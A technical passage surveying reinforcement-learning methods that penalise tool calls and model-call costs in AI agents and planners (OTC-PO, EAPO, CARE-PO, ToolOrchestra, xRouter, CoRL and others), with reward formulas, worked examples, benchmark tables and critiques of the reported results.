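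Suppose eight attempts use a tool once and seven succeed, while eight use no tool and one succeeds. The accuracy signal averages +0.75 for the attempts with the tool and −0.75 for those without. The weighted efficiency signal favours the attempts without the tool, but it averages only 0.05 in size, so training still strongly favours the tool. If all sixteen attempts succeed, the accuracy signal is zero and each attempt that used the tool gets −0.15 from the weighted efficiency signal. Here the weight controls how strongly training discourages an unneeded call, whereas λ in a single combined reward cancels when every attempt succeeds.

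*Act Wisely* trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, on about 5,000 prompts. The model could run code, for example to enlarge part of an image, and search for text or images. In one comparison, the tool-use rate was 98% after success-only training and 2% after training with the new method, which also gave higher accuracy. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, accuracy was 51.0% with no weight on efficiency, 52.7% at a weight of 0.10, 54.1% at 0.15 and 51.5% at 0.20. The paper attributes the decline at 0.20 to the loss of tool calls that hard questions need. The best weight is uncertain because there is only one result per setting, but all three weights gave higher accuracy than success-only training on this benchmark.

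A tool-use rate of 2% is plausible for questions that a model can usually answer by looking at the image. The same rate would be a warning sign in an agent that has to look up facts it doesn't know.

### Ranking attempts instead of weighting them

Li and colleagues object to weighted sums because they can miss points on the frontier, as with system B in the earlier example. ParetoPO begins with a weighted sum of success and the exponential tool score, and temporarily raises the rewards when recent results extend the frontier. In its second stage it ranks the attempts in each group by dominance. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1. The method sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that nothing remaining dominates, and continues until every attempt has a rank. Then

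advantage = number of ranks − rank + 1 + β × (s − 0.5),

where s orders attempts of the same rank from 0 to 1 by their weighted sum, and β is at most 1.

Ranking does not remove the need to choose a price. In the following example, α and β are both 1.

| Attempt | Rank | Advantage with weights 0.6 on success, 0.4 on tools | Advantage with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 call | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
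| Correct, 3 calls | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second and third attempts share a rank because one is correct and the other uses fewer calls, so which scores higher depends on the weights. With most of the weight on tool use, training rewards the wrong answer with fewer calls over the correct answer with more. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 80.0% of MATH500 with 0.9 calls per problem when the weights were 0.6 on success and 0.4 on tool use, and 71.5% with 0.6 calls when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

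The ranking helped at the better weights, where replacing it with ordinary group-relative advantages lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0% and slightly increased the number of calls. This does not show that the weighted sum missed frontier points, because the ranking also changes the size of the advantages.

### Penalties that come too early

An agent that has not yet learned to use a tool gains little from calling it. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong early penalty can therefore teach the agent to avoid tools before it discovers when they help. They criticise OTC-PO on these grounds but did not test it in their experiments. Zeng and colleagues' results are compatible with the argument, since they added their penalty only after training that rewarded only success had taught the models to use the interpreter.

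Chen and colleagues' own method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on how well the agent is doing. In each group of 16 attempts, at least two must work without tools, which tests whether the model can manage unaided. The reward is

reward = [d + (1 − d) × tool score] × score for the answer,

where d is the share of attempts that failed and the tool score is the exponential one with α = 1. Suppose a correct attempt makes two calls more than the shortest correct one. If only 2 of the 16 attempts succeed, it keeps 89% of its reward, and if 14 succeed, it keeps 24%.

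This fixes the lucky-guess example. Half of those attempts failed, so each successful search earns 0.52 instead of 0.05, above the new mean of 0.32. On average, searching now has a positive advantage and guessing a negative one.

Compared with success-only training, EAPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calls on four sets of search questions from 2.87 to 2.08 per question and raised its average F1 score from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls stayed at about one per problem. Removing the difficulty-based penalty raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, which made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps, as they had intended.

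Other methods exempt some calls from the charge:

- *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge.
- *ToolVision* (2026) charges 0.05 per call after the sixth. It also pays a bonus of up to 0.5 for correct answers that use tools, on questions where earlier tests showed that tools help.
- *Synthesize and Reward* uses the number of calls in a reference solution and allows half as many again, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six.

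The last two fix the free allowance in advance, so it doesn't shrink as the agent learns to make fewer calls.

### CARE-PO: a budget set before training

Ye and colleagues developed this idea furthest in CARE-PO (November 2026). They wanted to correct three faults in earlier methods: a standard of comparison that changes with the agent, a tendency for agents to stop calling tools, and a trade-off between success and cost that users cannot change after training.

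Ye and colleagues began with records of successful attempts at research questions. A judge model reduced each record to the shortest chain of essential steps and listed the evidence those steps had to find. The number of steps became the task's budget of tool calls. They used a second prompt to check that the chain was complete and achievable, and sent it back for correction if it wasn't. They kept only tasks whose original record had at least twice as many calls as the budget, and trained on 300 of these, with budgets of three to five calls and original records of seven to twelve.

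The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

reward = value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))],

u = charged calls / budget + share of the listed evidence not found.

A correct answer has a value of 1, and a wrong one gets up to 0.3 in partial credit for the evidence the agent found. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which keeps the efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.45. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls.

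γ sets the penalty for each call. It is 1.5 at the low effort setting and about 0.67 at the high one, which makes the penalty for a call near the budget 2.25 times as large at low effort. A tag in the prompt indicates which setting applies, and training mixes attempts at both settings with attempts that have no tag. A single model therefore learns both ways of working, and the user can choose between them with each request.

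For a task with a budget of four calls, the rewards are:

| Attempt | u | Reward at low effort | Reward at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all evidence found | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all evidence found | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 calls, all evidence found | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Correct, no calls, no evidence found | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls, no evidence found | 1 | 0 | 0 |

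Because of the charge for missing evidence, a correct guess earns no more than a correct answer that used the whole budget. But an agent that already knows the answer earns more by finding the evidence in two calls than by answering directly, so the reward encourages some unnecessary calls.

### What CARE-PO saved and what it lost

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with tools for searching the web, opening pages, running Python and reading files. They compared the models on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaging three runs. The OTC-PO result for the 27-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier point in training, because the final version had stopped calling tools.

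| Version | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 51.3%, 10.66 calls |
| OTC-PO | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9%, 7.60 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

With the 9-billion-parameter model, the high-effort setting raised success by 3.6 points and made 46% fewer calls. Moving from low to high effort added about one call per question and four successes per hundred questions, or about 25 calls per extra success.

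The high-effort setting led to more calls at all three model sizes, but to more successes only at the middle one. The smallest model succeeded equally often at both settings and made 50% more calls at high effort. The largest succeeded more often and made fewer calls at low effort.

When the untrained 9-billion-parameter model received a call budget in its prompt, it made slightly more calls than before and its success rate fell to 35.4%. The effort tags also had much smaller effects without training than with it.

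More than half of the saving at low effort came from fewer attempts reaching the limit of 20 calls. Most attempts that reached it had failed, and their share fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The total context the agent processed per question also fell, from 104,400 tokens to 34,600. But the judge model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

Making fewer calls lowered success on simpler questions. Ye and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions, most of which require combining two facts. CARE-PO did worse than the untrained model on all four sets, at both high and low effort. On 2Wiki, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 70.4% for CARE-PO at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. On Bamboogle, CARE-PO averaged half a call per question at low effort and got about 43% right, while at high effort it averaged 1.2 calls and got about 61%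 right.

The choice of training tasks may have contributed to the loss. Every task came with a record at least twice as long as necessary, so cutting calls was nearly always right during training, whereas a two-fact question has few calls to cut. However, at 27 billion parameters neither setting differed significantly from the untrained model on these questions, and at 4 billion neither was significantly worse. The 9-billion-parameter model had cut its calls most, to 23% of the original number at low effort.

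### When the agent stops calling tools

The most serious failure occurred when Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO. After step 300, the model's tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt, an example of call-count collapse. The collapse happened again in a longer run of 1,000 steps, and success on the training tasks fell with it. CARE-PO, trained for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, settled at about three calls per attempt.

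A method meant to remove waste can cause this in two stages. First, the agent sometimes succeeds without any calls, and these attempts score best. Under OTC-PO, they also set the standard for the whole group at zero calls, so every successful attempt that used a tool counts as wasteful. Second, as the agent makes fewer calls, such groups become more common and the pressure to avoid tools increases.

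In the second stage, no attempt in a group makes any calls, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between attempts, and none of them shows what a search would have achieved. The agent is rewarded when it answers correctly from memory. On questions it can't answer from memory, every attempt fails equally, so every advantage is zero. The agent can't relearn to use tools unless it happens to try one again.

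CARE-PO has a safeguard for each stage. The charge for missing evidence makes guessing less attractive, and the fixed budget doesn't tighten as the agent makes fewer calls. For the second stage, CARE-PO adds the recorded successful attempt that supplied the budget to each group of eight attempts. If all eight make no calls and fail, and the recorded attempt scores 0.55, the group mean is 0.06 instead of zero. Each failure then gets an advantage of −0.35 and the recorded attempt gets a positive one, which pushes the agent back towards using tools. When the agent is doing well, the recorded attempt usually scores below the mean. CARE-PO then sets that attempt's advantage to zero so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid the calls in it.

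The experiments do not establish which safeguard prevented the collapse. Ye and colleagues tested removing the charge for missing evidence only in the 9-billion-parameter model, which had not collapsed under OTC-PO either. Without the charge, calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 and success barely changed, so in normal training the charge reduces calls, mainly in attempts that fail. They report no test that removes the recorded attempt.

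The cause of OTC-PO's collapse is also less certain than the result. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse, but they trained at a learning rate of 0.000006 and the largest at 0.00001, so the higher learning rate may matter as much as the model's size. The run was also a rival team's reimplementation. A reference point that changes during training does not always lead to collapse. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a web research agent with a reward that compares calls and answer length with the most efficient correct attempts in the group. The agent's success on GAIA rose from 68.2% to 70.9%, while its tool-call rounds fell from 20.56 to 10.61.

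Xie and colleagues' formula would be risky on easier tasks because it divides the number of extra calls by the fewest calls in a correct attempt. If one attempt succeeds without any calls, the divisor is almost zero, and every attempt that used a tool gets almost no reward, however good its answer. Correct guesses should be rare on questions that take ten or twenty searches, which may explain why the method worked.

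Most agents that learn to make too few tool calls still make some. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) found that three standard ways of combining rewards, including GRPO and GDPO, could reduce tool use more than its own method did, but with lower or less stable accuracy.

This milder damage can be hard to see on a difficult benchmark. The 27-billion-parameter OTC-PO model saved before the collapse did slightly better than the untrained model on GAIA. On 2Wiki, it answered only 66.8% of questions correctly, with 2.11 calls per question, while the untrained model got about 80% right. CARE-PO at low effort got about 81% right with 2.44 calls. OTC-PO scored 14 points lower than CARE-PO while making only a third of a call fewer per question, so it must have been skipping calls that mattered. A developer who uses a call penalty should therefore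 test simple lookup questions separately and track the share of attempts that make no calls. That share was between 0.3% and 2.2% at the end of CARE-PO's training.

### Correcting the agent's estimate of a call's value

All these methods change the agent's penalty for making a call. By the break-even rule, an agent can also overuse tools because it overestimates how much they will help. In that case, correcting the estimate is the more direct remedy.

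Zeng and colleagues take this approach without a reward or a λ, by training models to prefer attempts with few calls. On a mixture of school and competition problems, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls (2.56 fewer per question), and its accuracy rose by 3%. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 1%.

The aim was to teach the models the limits of their own knowledge. Tool use fell most on questions that the models could answer reliably without tools. Before training, tools began to harm Qwen3-8B's performance on questions it answered correctly 80% of the time without them. After training, that threshold rose to 95%. But a preference for fewer calls also works much like a penalty, and results on competition problems were mixed. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B made slightly more calls after training and solved two more of the 30 problems. On AIME 2024, it made fewer calls and solved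 three fewer. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models learned to judge their own knowledge better or just to call tools less often.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first estimate the relevant probabilities, then put them in the prompt and let the agent reason about what to do. They tested the reasoning on a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can open a box to check it, which multiplies the final reward by a discount γ, or commit to a box. It should commit when its most likely box has a probability above γ. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, it should commit if γ is 0.5 and check first if γ is 0.9.

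Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of 100 puzzles when it was not given the probabilities. When it was given them, it did so in 94% of puzzles with written reasoning and 20% with reasoning turned off. The model could weigh cost against uncertainty when it reasoned in writing, but it needed to be given the probabilities.

Real tasks rarely come with such numbers. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and found its answers badly wrong, with an average gap of 62 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They corrected this with a curve fitted to other questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points. The agent should look a fact up when

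γ × chance of being right after the search > chance of being right now.

If an agent has a 30% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 58% chance after searching, it should search at γ = 0.6 and answer directly at γ = 0.5.

The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on 1,000 questions, a much smaller gain than in the puzzle. The agent searched on 65.3% of questions, up from 61.4%, but made a larger share of its searches when the charge was low.

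In a third task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it did not know. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward discounted for each action, the agent learned to test first every time, even when running the code reduced the reward only slightly. When it also received estimates of the likely format based on the file name, it learned to choose according to how much each action reduced the reward. The reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268, although the estimates were right only about two thirds of the time.

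### Price or estimate

A penalty is easier to apply to long tasks because it doesn't require anyone to know what the next search is worth. An agent stuck repeating the same call can learn to stop without estimating anything, and CARE-PO's largest savings came from such cases. *Calibrate-Then-Act* covers much simpler decisions, with at most one search per question or a few checks on a file. Halfway through a research task, the chance that one more search will change the answer depends on everything the agent has read, so a confidence curve fitted to short questions is unlikely to predict it.

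Estimates have the advantage that they can lead an agent to make either more calls or fewer. The untrained agent in Ding and colleagues' question test searched too little when the penalty for searching was low, and a higher penalty would have made that worse. An agent that reasons from estimates can also respond to a new penalty given in the prompt. An agent trained with a fixed penalty keeps acting on it until it is retrained, unless the training covered several penalties, as CARE-PO's did.

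Penalties and estimates can work together. Ding and colleagues' best agent on the file task had a penalty during training and estimates in its prompt. EAPO's attempts without tools serve a similar purpose to the estimates, but during training, because they help measure what the model can do unaided before the penalty applies in full. For the bakery's planner, a penalty would discourage a fifth search of the same folder, while an estimate could help it recognise that a missing invoice is worth one more search elsewhere.

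## Training experiments: charging a planner for the models it calls

The reward for a planner that calls other models has to include the cost of each call, because prices differ too much between models for a count of calls to be enough. The planner also has to keep working when developers add models or providers change prices.

### One reward for success, money, time and preference

*ToolOrchestra* trained its planner from Qwen3-8B with a group-relative method that used eight attempts at each task. Over at most 50 turns, the planner could search, run code or call other models, from small mathematics models to GPT-5. The training set contained general reasoning questions and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, such as railways and medicine.

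A failed attempt earns nothing. A successful one earns

reward = sum of (user's weight × scaled score),

where the scores cover success, money, time and the number of calls to each tool. Dollars, minutes and calls have different units, so the method scales each score within the group of eight. The best attempt on each measure gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others fall in between. If all eight are equal on a measure, the method ignores it.

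This scaling, like dividing by the standard deviation, ignores how large a saving is, so the user's weight on money is not a price in dollars. The method drops groups whose rewards hardly differ, but it can still keep a group whose costs differ by a fraction of a cent. If all eight attempts succeed and money is the only other measure with any weight, a weight of 1 always spreads the rewards enough to keep the group.

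The weights on tools can also reward unnecessary calls. In one sample preference, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services. The matching weights are 1 for local search and for two open models, and 0 for everything else, including success, money and time. A failed attempt still earns nothing, but a successful one earns more for each call to the three preferred tools. A successful attempt with ten local searches therefore earns more than one with two, although the employee only wanted to avoid outside services.

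During training, the available tools and prices changed from task to task so that the planner would not memorise one set. The prices came from ten providers.

### What the ToolOrchestra planner learned

The trained planner scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code. Across that benchmark and FRAMES, the planner cost an average of 9.2 cents per question, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5.

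| Planner | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | tau2-bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with all tools and models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents | 25.6 minutes |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with all tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 minutes |
| Trained planner with all tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 minutes |

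The lead on tau2-bench is uncertain. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which the researchers could not reproduce.

The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B best isolates the effect of training, because both planners had the same base model and tools. Training raised the scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Calls to GPT-5 changed the most, falling from 6.0 to 1.6 per task. Calls to GPT-5-mini rose from 0.5 to 1.7, and local searches from 0.8 to 1.8.

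*ToolOrchestra* doesn't compare its planner with one trained only for success, so it is less clear how much of the saving came from penalising the planner for the money and time it used. A planner trained only for success might also have learned to call GPT-5 less often, for example by asking better questions.

### New models and new prices

The researchers also replaced the models the planner could call with ones not used in its training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3. The planner received a description of each model's strengths and weaknesses. It still had the highest scores and the lowest cost of the seven planners tested, with 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 73.8% on FRAMES.

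However, the planner lost most of its cost advantage over untrained Qwen3-8B. Its cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents, only 8% below Qwen3-8B's. But its accuracy lead over Qwen3-8B grew on all three benchmarks. The planner may have learned to use helpers well in general, but learned when a cheap one is good enough only for the models it trained with. The new pool may also have contained fewer good cheap models, leaving less to save.

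A test with prices from a provider not used in training is less informative. The planner's scores barely changed and its cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. Costs hardly changed for planners that relied mainly on GPT-5 or Claude, so the new prices mostly affected open models. The results don't show whether the planner changed its calls or paid less for the same ones.

### Three penalty settings in xRouter

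xRouter's gated reward is simpler, with a single cost penalty, λ. Qian and colleagues trained three versions of a planner based on Qwen2.5-7B, with a low, a middle and a high λ. Averaging their published results over eight sets of mathematics and coding problems gives the following figures.

| Planner | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 0.94 cents |
| Untrained GPT-5-nano | 71.1% | 0.31 cents |
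| xRouter, low λ | 71.4% | 0.69 cents |
| xRouter, middle λ | 72.6% | 0.58 cents |
| xRouter, high λ | 71.1% | 0.65 cents |
| Untrained GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 0.94 cents |
| Untrained GPT-5 | 74.5% | 2.73 cents |

Raising λ from low to middle lowered the cost on seven of the eight sets, but raising it again increased the cost on six. The middle setting dominates the other two on these averages.

On a second group of six benchmarks, the highest λ did make the planner cheaper on five, but with large losses on the hard ones. Compared with the middle setting, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 42.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 76.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. (The paper's text credits the high setting with the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which contradicts its own table.)

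Some of this irregularity is probably due to chance. Moving from the middle to the high setting raised the cost by 47% on AIME 2024 and lowered it by 44% on AIME 2025. With one trained planner per setting, we cannot separate the effect of λ from variation between training runs and between small tests.

Qian and colleagues hoped the planner would learn to combine models, for instance by switching after a poor intermediate result. Instead, it learned to read the question, pick a model and format the answer. They conclude that standard reinforcement learning does not explore enough to find more elaborate strategies. But to control cost and delay, they had disabled calling several models at once and chaining calls, and had limited each attempt to three turns, so the planner could not have found strategies outside those limits. The cost penalty also discourages a second call unless it clearly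 helps.

When five models were later added to the pool, the planner's accuracy held steady or improved, but it chose stronger models and its costs rose. Training a planner with a cost penalty on one pool therefore does not determine how much it will spend with another.

MAO-ARAG, the question-answering system with a separate charge for each search, got its best scores when trained without a cost penalty. Chen and colleagues report that this version averaged an F1 of 52.9 on seven question sets, against 44.4 for the untrained planner and 49.8 for the best rival method. On the two sets where they recorded spending, training without a penalty raised the token cost per question by 75%, from $0.00064 to $0.00112, and the number of searches from 1.56 to 2.27, while F1 rose by 4 points. The extra tokens therefore cost about 1.2 cents for each additional fully correct answer, excluding the cost of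 searches. Most buyers would accept that price, so the higher spending is not evidence of waste.

### Cheap workers for mathematics, expensive ones for household tasks

A good planner should spend more on some kinds of task than on others. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that sets one intermediate goal at a time, divides it into subtasks and assigns each to a worker. The planner could choose between a cheap worker and one that cost twice as much per token. During training, the cheap worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld household tasks.

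In the sample configuration, the cheap and expensive workers are both Qwen2.5-7B, but the cheap one can read 2,048 tokens and the expensive one 4,096. If the experiment used this configuration, the planner learned which tasks need a longer context. That would fit ALFWorld, where the worker has to keep track of rooms and objects, but the experiment would not show that the planner can tell when a problem needs a more intelligent model.

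The cheap worker's share also rose on GAIA, from 62% to 77%, although the system solved only about a fifth of those tasks. The reward may have contributed, because E³-Orch scores performance and cost separately, with weights of 1 and 0.1, and penalises cost whether or not an attempt succeeds. When every attempt fails, the cheapest one therefore earns the highest reward, as it would under an additive penalty.

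Liu and colleagues also trained the planner without the cost score, which gives unusually direct evidence of what a price does.

| Tasks | With the cost score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3%, 6,200 tokens | 50.6%, 11,300 tokens |
| Household tasks and shopping | 66.5%, 3,300 tokens | 65.1%, 5,700 tokens |
| Research questions | 14.2%, 10,400 tokens | 13.5%, 12,900 tokens |

Without the cost score, the planner used 24% to 82% more tokens (weighted by each worker's price) and did no better, so the extra spending was wasted, at least on average.

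How the planner organised its work mattered about as much. When it had to plan the whole task at once instead of one goal at a time, token use rose by 27% to 85% and performance fell by 4 to 6 points. Unlike xRouter's planner, this one also learned to run workers in parallel, which its software and instructions explicitly supported. It did so for 17% to 40% of its calls, depending on the benchmark.

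### Hiding the workers' names

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to choose among nine commercial models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.6. A correct answer scores between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and a wrong one scores at most 0.1, for a plan in the right format. Any correct answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one, regardless of cost.

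The reward uses the square root of an attempt's cost, relative to the range of recent attempts, so going from 1 cent to 4 cents reduces the reward as much as going from 4 cents to 9. This discourages the first expensive call more than later ones, because another call reduces the reward little once an attempt is already expensive.

During reinforcement learning, the planner received only labels such as "worker 1" for the models, and the program reassigned the labels for each attempt. When Cui and colleagues trained an earlier version of the planner with the real names visible, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in each subject area, while the cost per question rose from 16 to 82 cents, so each additional correct answer cost more than $65. The cost penalty was evidently too weak to overcome the planner's existing associations with well-known models.

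The final system averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks at 10 cents per question. The strongest rival, AgentOrchestra, averaged 66.2% at $1.21. The stages of training had different effects:

| Stage | Average accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 48.1% | 17.9 cents |
| Copying a stronger planner's successful attempts | 61.3% | 16.9 cents |
| Group-relative training | 74.5% | 16.1 cents |
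| Attempts that branch from a shared beginning | 76.0% | 17.1 cents |
| Separate credit for each turn | 77.0% | 10.1 cents |

Accuracy rose by 28 points before the cost changed much. Nearly all the saving came in the last stage, when each turn received its own advantage instead of one shared by every turn in the attempt. This fits the earlier argument that a single reward for a long attempt does not show which of its calls were useless. However, the result comes from one sequence of training runs, and the last stage also added small rewards for well-formed steps and repairs.

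Cui and colleagues also ran *ToolOrchestra*'s method in their own set-up, where it cost 81 cents per question and scored below many cheaper systems. Methods often do worse when rival teams reproduce them, but the high cost is consistent with the small savings *ToolOrchestra* reported with unfamiliar models.

### Budgets instead of penalties

Developers who cannot put a value on success can give the planner a budget instead. Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, trained a planner called CoRL with the rule

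reward = accuracy if cost ≤ B, and 0 if cost > B.

The planner's prompt includes a budget level (low, medium or high), and the value of B in training depends on that level. One planner can therefore learn three levels of spending, much as CARE-PO learned two levels of effort.

The rule treats all spending within the budget alike. If the budget B is 10 cents, a correct answer for 2 cents earns as much reward as one for 10, so the planner has no incentive to save the other 8. A correct answer for 11 cents earns nothing, the same as a wrong one. The limit affects only the reward and doesn't stop an attempt that goes over budget, so a company that needs a firm limit still has to enforce it in software.

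CoRL's planner was based on Qwen2.5-7B and could call GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 or o3. The table gives accuracy and total cost for each test set.

| System | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 81.6%, $0.19 | 18.8%, $0.04 |
| o3 alone | 93.8%, $5.64 | 84.2%, $2.05 |
| CoRL, low budget | 90.0%, $4.65 | 72.5%, $1.98 |
| CoRL, medium budget | 94.0%, $6.25 | 79.2%, $2.33 |
| CoRL, high budget | 95.8%, $5.87 | 86.7%, $2.40 |

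The words "low", "medium" and "high" changed the planner's behaviour but did not reliably control its spending. With a high budget, the planner beat o3 on all four test sets but also cost more on all four. On MATH500, each additional correct answer cost only about 2 cents. On AIME 2025, the medium budget was both less accurate and more expensive than o3, and the low budget saved 3% of o3's cost but scored almost 12 points lower. On MATH500, the planner spent more with a medium budget than with a high one.

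Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, instead hold reliability fixed and minimise cost. In each round of their system, a cheap model writes its reasoning and an answer. An expensive model reads this, judges whether the answer is right and gives its own short answer. This keeps the expensive model's cost low because it reads much more than it writes. A small neural network then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, up to a maximum of four.

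The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one. The network gives each of its three options a probability. The system follows every option whose probability is above a threshold and collects all the resulting answers, of which there can be up to eight. It adjusts the threshold as questions come in so that

P(the set contains the right answer, or no available choice would have produced it) ≥ 1 − α.

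Si and colleagues set α to 0.1 and 0.2. Their method cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving methods at the same reliability on HotpotQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

The system can meet a 90% coverage target even if its answer sets contain the right answer less often, because questions that neither model can answer count as covered. If these make up 30% of a company's questions, the sets need to contain the right answer to only 60% of all questions. Someone also has to pick the right answer from each set, and an optional penalty on larger sets can reduce that work.

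The guarantee also depends on assumptions. While the network is still learning, reliability approaches the target only if the questions are independent draws from the same source and the network settles. A final adjustment on separate questions removes the need for the network to settle, but future questions must still resemble those used for the adjustment. If the questions change arbitrarily, the theory limits only the average error over a long run. None of these results guarantees 90% reliability for a particular question or kind of question, such as the hardest ones.

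Changing a model's price and watching what a planner chooses directly tests whether the planner responds sensibly to prices, which budgets and guarantees alone do not show. In MeterRouter's price test, the planner chose the large model first 92% of the time at a tenth of its normal price, 23% at the normal price and never at ten times that price. That is the direction the break-even rule predicts. Judging whether the planner switched models on the right questions requires knowing how much the large model would have helped on each.

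### How much of the gain comes from the planner

A trained planner can look good because the models it calls are good. As with model selectors, a fair baseline is a random mixture of two simpler systems with the same average cost as the planner. The mixtures below are calculated from the published accuracies and costs.

| Planner and test | Planner | Random mixture at the same cost | Systems in the mixture |
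|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolOrchestra*, Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES | 56.7% | 46.1% | GPT-5 with and without search and code |
| xRouter, middle λ, eight sets | 72.6% | 72.2% | Untrained GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini |
| CoRL, low budget, MATH500 | 90.0% | 91.6% | GPT-4.1-nano and o3 |
| CoRL, low budget, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | GPT-4.1-nano and o3 |
| CoRL, low budget, AIME 2025 | 72.5% | 82.2% | GPT-4.1-nano and o3 |

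Only *ToolOrchestra*'s planner clearly beats choosing between models at random. Part of its advantage comes from having more models to call, but the untrained planner with the same models did worse and cost three times as much. xRouter's training turned a poor planner into a decent one, but sending questions at random to two small commercial models would have given nearly the same result. CoRL's low-budget setting did no better than chance on any of its four test sets.

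*Uno-Orchestra* is harder to judge because its main comparison has no result for Claude Opus working alone, though Cui and colleagues name it as a baseline. Their system scored 69.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini alone scored 76.8% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of that benchmark, for less than half a cent per question. The scores aren't directly comparable because the conditions differ, but they suggest that one well-chosen model might do better than Uno-Orchestra on some of the 13 benchmarks.

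The planner may not need to be sophisticated, either, since a much smaller model can evidently copy most of what a larger one has learned. In MAO-ARAG, a 0.5-billion-parameter planner trained to copy the trained 7-billion-parameter planner scored 53.6 on two sets of questions, compared with 54.2 for the larger one. Further reinforcement learning raised the smaller planner's score to 53.9.

Checking can also replace much of the planner's judgement. In a comparison of coding agents, a system that always used the cheapest worker and checked each handoff did as well as one that chose a worker for each job. The theory of cascades predicts this result when checks are reliable. Choosing the right worker in advance matters more when mistakes are hard to detect, as in research questions, or when a failed attempt is expensive.

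### Costs that the rewards leave out

The rewards in *ToolOrchestra*, xRouter, CoRL and *Uno-Orchestra* are gated, so they don't depend on what a failed attempt costs. On Humanity's Last Exam, where even *ToolOrchestra*'s planner fails 63% of the time, such a reward doesn't reflect the money spent on most attempts.

Some rewards also count only part of each attempt's cost. E³-Orch counts only the text that workers write. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a worker that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 costs 1.2 cents for reading and 0.6 cents for writing, so the reward would leave out two thirds of the bill. It would also leave out the planner's work in setting goals, writing plans and combining results. Jin and colleagues likewise list no cost for their planner, which matters little with a 7-billion-parameter model but would matter with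 a large one.

None of the rewards has a term for prompt caching, so a trained planner may switch between models too readily.

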